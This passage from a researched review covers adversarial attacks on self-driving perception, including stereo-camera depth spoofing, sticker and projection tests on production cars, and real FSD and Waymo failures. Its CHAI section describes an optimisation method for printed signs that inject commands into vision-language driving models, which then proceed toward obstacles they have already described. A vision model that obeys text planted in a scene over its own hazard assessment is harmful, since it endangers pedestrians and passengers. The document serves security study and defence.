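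The physical test was much simpler. A small car drove indoors behind another that carried a phone as the screen. The rear car, which was the victim, was meant to go straight throughout. Its steering angle averaged 20.5 degrees to the left when the screen showed the left-turn picture, and 10 to 13 degrees to the right when it showed the right-turn picture. The attack therefore affected a real camera and real steering, but the test did not include a route, a junction or a destination.

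In simulation, pictures designed using one version of TCP also worked on two other versions, and the car followed between 79% and 100% of each of four routes. These models are closely related, so the result is weak evidence about whether the pictures would work on an unknown system in a production car.

### False distances from two cameras

A car can recognise an object correctly and still misjudge how far away it is. *Stereo cameras* estimate distance from two images taken side by side. If B is the distance between the cameras and d is the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the images, its distance is

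D = fB / d

The software finds the shift d by matching details in the two images. If a pattern repeats, the software can match a stripe in one image to the wrong stripe in the other. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, B is 0.12 metres and the true shift is 12 pixels, which puts the object at 10 metres. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the software may instead find a shift of 16 pixels, which would put the object at 7.5 metres, or 8 pixels, which would put it at 15 metres.

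Earlier researchers had found other ways to exploit this matching. In *DoubleStar* (2021), projected lights created a false nearby obstacle because the software treated two different bright spots as the same object. Simple repetition did not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the software estimated that a plain repeating patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues reported in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that simple repeating patterns can give an attacker fine control over the distance a stereo camera estimates. They traced the weakness to how these cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

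According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team also tested the attack in a real driving setting. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern on to the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle too close. Half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

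The duration is shorter than in the stop sign attacks, which had to keep an object hidden for much of the approach. Emergency braking has to react quickly, so it probably has less time to check an apparent obstacle against later frames. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous than making it seem closer, but the reported driving result was unnecessary braking.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that the error can also happen without an attacker. The university gives the stripes of a fence as an example of a risky pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed a new one that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false distances.

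### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model can read words in a scene and treat them as instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), presented at a machine-learning security conference in 2026, introduces a way to exploit this with printed signs.

The attacker gives a separate language model a description of the target's task, and the language model suggests short commands. A program puts each command on a sign in several images and records whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. These results go back to the language model, which suggests new commands. The study kept up to ten phrases.

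The program then searches for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour. If I₁ to Iₙ are the images, g adds a sign with settings π, p is the question put to the target model f and tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for image i, the aim is to

maximise over π the number of images for which f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = tᵢ

The program tries many random combinations, keeps the most successful ones and draws more like them. It needs only the target's outputs, not its gradients.

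A sign's appearance can decide whether it works. In one street scene with people crossing, a sign saying "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another. But the wording mattered more. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, optimised phrases in plain colours worked 66% of the time, compared with 58% for a random phrase in optimised colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 84%.

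#### Two models, photographs and a small car

The driving tests used DriveLM, a system that runs a vision-language model through a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on the images used in the search. The table shows how often GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the answer the attacker wanted in other tests.

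| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL's 51.3% overstates the effect of the attacker's sign, because the model gave the attacker's answer for a third of the street images even with no sign present. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better.

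The street images were still photographs, so no car acted on the model's answers. In the small-car test, another small vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and photographed the scene with the car's own camera in different positions and light. The percentages count the model's commands, not collisions. The study's closed-loop simulation used a drone. A sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

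CHAI can make a model follow a sign despite recognising a hazard, whereas some other attacks make the model misread a sign. In the small-car test, GPT-4o correctly described the vehicle in front and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In one street scene, pedestrians were crossing and DriveLM identified them, but it still chose to turn left. Better pedestrian detection alone would not prevent this error, because the model had already detected the pedestrians but gave the sign more weight.

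Images without instructions can also mislead driving models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put abstract patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard in CARLA. Three vision-language models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patterns. The errors lasted six to eight successive frames taken half a second apart, so averaging a few frames would not remove them. These figures again measure how often the models recommended unsafe actions, not how often cars crashed.

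#### Defences and newer models

A driving model can't ignore all text, because a handwritten sign may say the road ahead is closed. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow helpful text and reject misleading text. Its main tests involved image editing and household robots, with driving as a further example.

In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading instructions and 65.0% of the helpful ones. The newer GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o's 8.0% is far below CHAI's success rate, probably because these signs used simple overlaid text and the attacker did not search for the best wording. The tasks were also different.

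Chang and colleagues then divided the work among three models. One extracts instructions from the scene, another decides whether to follow them, and the last makes the plan. With this setup, misleading text succeeded at most 3.3% of the time against each of the seven models tested. GPT-5 now followed 97% of the helpful instructions, but DeepSeek, a small open model, followed only 38%.

Another defence, in *Devil in the Lens* (2026), blurs suspicious text before the model processes the image. It often reduced attack success by more than 80%, but the tests involved wearable devices. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a newer driving model that reasons before it plans. The model often ignored clearly worded malicious prompts, which barely changed its planned paths. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the model would respond to a printed sign optimised with CHAI.

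### Do extra sensors and maps solve the problem?

Lidar should still detect a pedestrian whose T-shirt fools the camera. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of cross-check between sensors, but they did not test it and do not consider it a complete defence.

An attacker can also target the camera and lidar together. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work in which coordinated physical changes caused matching errors in the data from both sensors. Another attack used false laser signals shaped to agree with the camera images, which allowed them to pass a consistency check. Such attacks take more effort than printing a sticker, but they show that both sensors can fail together.

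Software that merges sensor data can also pass on a camera's error. The stereo-camera study included a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The University of Florida reports that the team found the same basic vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and models it tested.

Another sensor helps against the CHAI attack only if it can override the model's decision. The camera had already provided enough information to identify the obstacle, so adding lidar data to the same model might not change the decision. A separate emergency brake that responds to lidar and can't read signs would be a better safeguard.

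A map can reveal that a car has misread a permanent sign, but navigation data did not prevent the hijacking attack. The victim's car had satellite positioning and directions to its real destination and still followed the attacker. A program that compared the car's position with its planned route should detect the first wrong turn, but it would have to treat the turn as suspicious and not just calculate a new route.

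### What simulation leaves out

The simulated cars in these studies ran open research software, whose weaknesses may differ from those of a manufacturer's private system. Wang and colleagues combined parts from several open projects and say that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear. A production car may keep detected signs in memory for longer or combine evidence differently. Outsiders don't know how its software handles unusual images, so it could be easier to attack in some respects and harder in others.

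Simulated camera images also leave out many effects of a real camera, such as dirt on the lens, automatic exposure and vibration. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring detection rates on real video, but they filmed with a phone on sunny days. The small-car tests used real cameras, though at short range and, in the hijacking study, indoors. The car in that study sent its images over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which sent back steering commands. Neither small-car test reproduced the speed or braking distance of a full-sized car.

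The simulator can affect the results. Sun and colleagues attribute some of their failed hijacks to software crashes in CARLA, and others to traffic lights or to roads too narrow for the two cars to drive in formation. A driver in the attacking car might handle some of these situations better, but unpredictable traffic could make others harder.

The experiments also provide little evidence about fallback behaviour, such as slowing down when sensors disagree, pulling over or asking a remote worker for help. These responses could prevent a collision after an attack has fooled the main system, but an attacker may want to trigger them. Sun and colleagues describe work by Wan and colleagues in which seemingly harmless physical conditions made cautious planning software stop the vehicle and keep it stopped. Someone could exploit this caution, which also protects pedestrians, to halt a driverless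 taxi by placing an object beside the road.

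## Tests on production cars

Manufacturers keep their driving software private, so researchers who test a production car can rarely measure how its models classify a single frame. They mostly observe what the car displays or does. An attack that succeeds in such a test is stronger evidence of a vulnerable car than a misread frame, but when an attack fails, it is hard to tell why.

### Early demonstrations

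#### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, and its Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane.

The lab's team first tried to hide a lane line. They found patches that made the left line disappear from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice the patches. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

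They then tried to make the system detect a lane line that wasn't there, reasoning that a system that recognises badly worn lines might also accept other marks. When they edited three tiny squares into a camera image, the system reported a lane line with high confidence. They put small stickers on the road at a junction to get the same effect. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them into the oncoming lane. The paper doesn't give the number of runs.

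In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to. That reasoning doesn't apply to a driverless car such as Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly called the research "solid work".

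The team also triggered the automatic wipers by showing the car a computer-generated texture on a television. Tesla objected that no driver would face a television directly in front of the windscreen. In a third test, the team broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a gamepad. An intruder who can do this has little need for altered images. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability before the lab reported it.

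#### Tape on a speed limit sign

In 2020 the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, which used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The researchers designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier and found that the stickers also made the Mobileye system misread a 35 mph sign. They then used fewer and fewer stickers, until a strip of black tape about 5 cm long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car display 85 mph.

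The cruise control on these cars could use the speed limit read by the camera. When the driver switched it on with a double tap of the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to affect the car's speed only after a double tap.

The strip of tape was much simpler than the optimised patterns in most sign experiments, and many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change. The tape worked by making one digit look more like another, so the test is weak evidence that complex patterns transfer to production cars, and the original stickers are better evidence.

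McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both were grateful, but neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and McAfee couldn't fool the newest one in a very limited test on a 2020 car. Tesla's newest models no longer used Mobileye cameras by then.

#### Projected pedestrians and a half-second stop sign

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with pictures of ordinary objects instead of special patterns. A *phantom* is a projected or displayed picture that such a system treats as a real object. In a 2020 test, they projected a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5, and the car braked from 29 to 23 km/h. Projected lane markings made the car steer towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla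 Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a phantom stop sign appeared for only half a second, in nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement played on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes another test, using a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 Pro, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. When a drone projected a false sign onto a building, the speed limit shown by the device rose from 30 to 90 km/h.

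The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a flat picture. Nassi and colleagues think that Tesla had chosen to be "better safe than sorry" and let the car react to obstacles that only the camera detected. If a car brakes only when two sensors both detect an obstacle, a projected pedestrian will not stop it, but an attacker can prevent it from braking for a real pedestrian by hiding that person from either sensor.

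The researchers told Threatpost that Mobileye saw no vulnerability, because its system had detected an image of a road sign and was meant to accept it. They said Tesla declined to comment because they had switched on an experimental stop sign function. The researchers replied that this setting did not affect the braking for the pedestrian or the steering.

Mobileye's answer is reasonable for a device that only has to find signs, but a car that acts on signs also needs to recognise, as a human driver does, that a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement is not an instruction. Nassi and colleagues therefore trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. Together they detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object.

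### Three sign attacks on four cars

These demonstrations show mistakes by particular cars, but not how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test across several makes, which they reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at a security conference in 2025. By their count, only two earlier studies of printed signs had included a production car. Each used a single model and made one attempt per test.

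The team, which included several of the researchers behind the 2023 stop sign simulations, tested four cars from a list of five: the 2024 Hyundai Tucson and the 2023 versions of the Mazda CX-30, Nissan Sentra, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The team therefore had five pairings of car and sign to attack, two with a stop sign and three with a 25 mph sign.

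The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had been reported to work on models other than the ones they were designed on. These were Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 attack on detectors, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. All three use a printed pattern that a program has optimised over many views of the sign. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. In trials on known models, the rebuilt 2018 attack and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than its published rate.

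An attacker doesn't know the model inside a production car, so the team designed each pattern on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five cases make 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

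| Attack | Success on unknown models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both worked against stop sign recognition in the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs. The same car displayed every altered 25 mph sign correctly.

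The attacks' published success rates did not predict how they performed on these cars. The 2018 attack had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, and its inventors had fooled an unnamed production car with it, but it failed on all four cars here. The results also depended on the substitute model. The 2018 attack worked only when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked only when they used YOLOv5.

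With an average success rate of 6.67%, an attacker who prints one pattern without testing it is unlikely to fool a car. Owners of the vulnerable model face a higher risk, because anyone could have rented that car, tried all six altered stop signs in an afternoon, and kept the two that worked.

Wang and colleagues don't know why this car was so easy to fool. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that new detector designs take years to reach production cars. They told the maker about the results.

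### Sign memory

While investigating why most attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been.

In every run, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. For example, after a minute without a sign in view, the new speed limit appeared on the display just as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. An ordinary tracker keeps an object for at most about three seconds. These cars stored both the type of sign and its position, and cleared the entry only after driving past it. The fourth car, which recognises only stop signs, no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds in any run.

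Sign memory makes hiding a sign much harder. In the 2023 simulations, the attacker only had to hide the sign over the stretch where the car would start to brake, but a car with sign memory may already have recorded the sign from farther away.

The car's memory of signs has the opposite effect on attacks that create false signs, making them more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack always works during one half of the approach and never during the other, so that it succeeds in 50% of frames. An attack meant to hide a real sign would fail every time, because the car would detect the sign in the half where the attack doesn't work and keep it in memory, while an attack meant to make a false sign appear would succeed every time, because the car would store the false sign in the same way.

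#### Ten chances to read a sign

Let m be the number of chances that a car has to detect and memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the probability that the attack succeeds at chance i. If the chances are independent, the probability that a hiding attack works overall is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

because it has to succeed every time. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so its probability is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

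A hiding attack must succeed at every chance, so if it succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten chances, its overall probability of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so with a 10% success rate at each of ten chances, its overall probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

The assumption that the ten chances are independent is probably a poor one, because successive pictures of a sign look much alike. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real approaches probably fall between full independence and identical outcomes.

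The number of chances depends on speed. If the car can detect the sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise what it detects, then

m = d / (v · t)

The experiment shows that one second is long enough for t, though the true value may be shorter. With t at one second and d at 40 metres, the car has about 18 chances to detect the object at 5 mph but only 3 at 30 mph. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would succeed at all of them about 15% of the time at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The slow drives on the roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

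#### Old results with memory added

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to recalculate how well the printed stop signs fooled research models. They filmed the signs from up to 30 metres away and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the 2018 attack hid the sign 56.8% of the time, averaged over distance, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. On the same two measures, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. Against six models that the attacker didn't know, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

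SIB's inventors had also designed an appearing attack, which did worse than their hiding attack when measured frame by frame. With memory included, the appearing attack did better, with an estimated success rate of 64.2% on the unknown models, compared with 12.4% for the hiding attack.

Memory can't be the only reason the production cars did so well. The car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and poor transfer is the more likely explanation for that. The only car that the attacks fooled did have memory, so the two successful patterns must have kept the sign hidden for almost the whole approach.

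#### Limits of the rooftop tests

Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. If an attack succeeded in 30% of drives, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the car many chances to read the sign, and that they observed no variation between runs. They also point out that 30 drives per test would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed. They drove only on sunny afternoons, so the results don't cover rain, dusk or headlights.

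The tests also judged success by the car's display rather than its braking, which can understate the danger. In the filmed tests on a known model, SIB hid the stop sign at least 99% of the time beyond 15 metres, but only 57% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. If a car first recognises the sign from 8 metres away, it displays the sign before passing it, so the attack counts as a failure. At 56 km/h, however, the simulated car in the 2023 study needed about 20 metres to stop.

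The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure counts all the cars sold by the five brands, including the brand the team didn't test, and assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one tested. The signs were temporary, so no stored map could have contained them. A car that uses a map might do better with permanent signs.

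None of the 30 combinations was designed to make a car mistake one sign for another, as McAfee's tape did. How a car's memory affects such attacks depends on a design choice that outsiders don't know. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a speed limit attack has to work only during the last few metres.

### Tests on newer cars

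#### False signs on two production cars

Sign memory should help attacks like DiffSign, which disguises false signs as logos or street art. In 2025, Ma and colleagues, two of whom were on the rooftop team, tried DiffSign on the sign recognition systems of two production cars from leading brands. They used two types of sign in different positions, drove each scenario ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time overall.

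The mathematics of memory would predict this contrast with 6.67%, but memory may not explain all of it, because DiffSign is also newer than the three hiding attacks and its patterns transfer better. Ma and colleagues also used a simulator to test how a car would respond to a false sign. The false sign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while older attacks caused none.

A false stop sign or a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision, which is a different risk from that of a hidden stop sign. The attacker can put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In a car that only displays the signs it detects, the same picture would put a wrong symbol on the dashboard.

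#### Flashing lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied whether emergency vehicle lights could disrupt a car's vision. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashing lights, and ran the video through four openly available detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. The problem was worst in the dark, and adding a tracker didn't solve it.

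Feldman and colleagues tested a production camera rather than a production car, because they had no access to Tesla's own detector. They say their findings may not match what happens inside a Tesla. They repeated the test with cameras from another Level 2 car and five simpler driver-assistance devices, and found the same fluctuation.

NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked them, but said that its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws does not cover "adversarial modifications to the environment". Researchers therefore have less incentive to report a sticker or projection that fools the car than to report a software flaw.

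#### A wall painted as a road

The best-known recent tests come from YouTube. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall printed to look like the road ahead. The car hit the wall at 40 mph, while a Lexus with lidar stopped in time, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-driving Tesla crashes into wall painted to look like a road* (2025). MotorBiscuit points out that Rober used Autopilot, not the more advanced software Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which still requires driver supervision.

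Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. His 2022 Model Y failed to detect the wall on each run, and he had to brake hard to avoid it, as PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports. The Model Y ran software version 12.5.4.2 on the older Hardware 3, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025). His 2025 Cybertruck did better, but the two vehicles differed in age, hardware and software, so the test can't show which of these was responsible.

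A printed wall is an unusual attack because it requires a very large object across the whole road, and it might well fool a person for a moment too. Lidar helps because the wall is solid. It would help a driverless taxi much less with a DiffSign picture on a billboard, since lidar would detect an ordinary billboard and the false stop sign appears only in the camera image.

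## What has happened on public roads

US regulators have not attributed any crash in their main investigations of Tesla and Waymo to an adversarial image or to poisoned training data. Those investigations concern crashes in poor visibility, traffic violations and driverless cars that passed stopped school buses. News coverage of attacks on car vision up to December 2026 seems to describe only researchers' demonstrations, such as the tape on a speed limit sign. The survey by Gupta and Passerone mentions two well-known crashes, of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and of an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but attributes neither to an attack.

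The regulators' files and news reports used here are American and are only part of the record. Court records, incident databases and authorities in other countries could have a case that appears in neither.

### Why an attack could go unrecorded

An attack is recorded only if somebody notices the car's error and suspects that another person caused it. The US crash-reporting order does not require a report when a car runs a stop sign at an empty junction, and hardly any stop signs have cameras to film the error. School buses are an unusual exception. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a bus in Austin, Texas, that had cameras to film vehicles passing its extended stop arms.

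Crash reports can also arrive late or not at all. Tesla did not report a fatal crash that happened on 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) (FSD is Tesla's Full Self-Driving software). Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

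Searching for even a known type of error is slow. In early 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records of possible traffic violations to check by hand, at about 300 a day, because keyword searches had returned so many irrelevant records (Asianet Newsable, *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, 2026). Tesla could search for traffic violations by keyword, but it is hard to think of a keyword for a camera misled by a patterned sticker, since the driver may not notice the error and the software may not detect it.

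Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation. Nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

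An investigator who suspects that a sticker fooled a car can run the original camera frames through the car's software version, once with the sticker and once with it edited out. Crash recorders store data such as speed and braking, so the frames have to come from another source, usually the carmaker. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for vehicle video, internal network logs, recorder data and reconstructions of what the car had displayed before each crash (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). There seems to be no routine test for adversarial images, and some attacks would leave little to test. An infrared projection disappears when the attacker switches it off, and the trigger for a backdoor may be an ordinary yellow sticker.

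An investigator could also wrongly categorize an attack as reduced visibility. NHTSA's letter defines that term to include "light sources" that stop the system from classifying objects properly. Both the setting sun and a projector aimed at a camera would fit that definition.

How much the empty record shows depends on the chance q that somebody recognises and reports an attack. If n attacks are independent, the probability that none enters the record is

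(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack had a 5% chance of being recorded, 20 attacks would all go unrecorded 36% of the time. At 50%, that would happen about one time in a million. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably low for a single misread sign and much higher for repeated attacks in one place. The record is therefore reasonable evidence against a large campaign but poor evidence against a few isolated attacks.

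### Failures to see

Vision systems also fail without an attacker. A car can fail to detect signals, signs and lane markings accurately, or it can fail to respond to them appropriately. NHTSA distinguishes between the two in its questions to Tesla about traffic violations (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

The crashes in poor visibility are mostly detection failures. By March 2026 NHTSA was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which drivers had used FSD in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In several of them FSD, which relies on cameras alone, lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave the driver no warning or gave one too late to react. Tesla had developed an update that helps the software detect when its cameras are impaired, but Tesla's analysis found that it might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

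A lorry lost in glare and a lorry hidden by an adversarial pattern have much the same effect on the planning software, because in both cases the lorry is missing from the list of objects. But the two problems need different remedies. Glare degrades a large part of the image, so a monitoring program has something to detect. A printed pattern can leave the image sharp, so a program that looks for impaired cameras would probably miss it.

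#### Red lights in Maryland

Traffic lights are a less clear case. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas on FSD had reportedly broken traffic laws, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025)). Some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong colour for a traffic light, which suggests that it misperceived the light. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. A car that missed the light would have had no reason to stop for it, so these cars may have detected the red light and then made a bad decision, or perhaps misread the light while waiting.

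Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. Something about the junction seems to have caused the error repeatedly, as an adversarial object would, although nobody designed it to. The repetition also helped investigators. An attacker who left a pattern in place for weeks might create a similar cluster, but one who removed it after fooling a single car would not.

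In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on. That alone doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the sign or detected it and drove on.

### Failures to decide

The Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses in the autumn of 2025 are a clearer example of bad decisions. They slowed or stopped for the buses, then set off again while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses, and a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars as obstructing the school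 bus, and they drove on to clear its path.

All 3,067 driving systems in the recall had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

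A human made the critical mistake in at least one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistance worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, so human drivers did no better. Asking a person for help is a sensible fallback when a car is unsure, but the person can be wrong, and a car that misclassifies an adversarial image with high confidence may not ask.

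Flooded roads produced a similar failure. In April 2026 Waymo began recalling 3,791 vehicles because they could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but still fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo issued another recall because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Passing a closure sign could be either kind of failure.

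The cars had already stopped for the school buses before they made the error, so better cameras would not have prevented it. The CHAI experiments exploited the same gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it, using printed commands to make a model proceed towards an obstacle it had correctly described.

### What an induced error could do

The table matches the road failures with attacks that could plausibly cause similar behaviour. None of the failures is known to have involved an attacker.

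| Failure on the road | Attack that could cause something similar | Outcome without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FSD drives on in glare or dust, in several cases without detecting a vehicle ahead | A hiding attack on a vehicle | Nine crashes, one fatal |
| FSD enters a junction against a red light | An attack that changes how the system reads the signal | Six crashes, four with injuries |
| A Tesla stands still in a live traffic lane | An appearing attack, such as a false stop sign | Two fatal crashes, with Tesla's reasons redacted |
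| A Waymo car stops for a school bus and then passes it | A written command to proceed | 12 citations and no collisions before the recall |

These outcomes show how severe an error can be, but not how likely an attack is to cause one. They also cannot be used to calculate how often errors lead to crashes, because investigators learn of nearly every fatal crash but miss most harmless mistakes. The school-bus incidents suggest that many errors end without a collision because nobody happens to be in the way. An attacker could make a collision more likely by choosing a busy junction. Similarly, the better-timed attack on the model in the car-racing game did far more damage than random interference.

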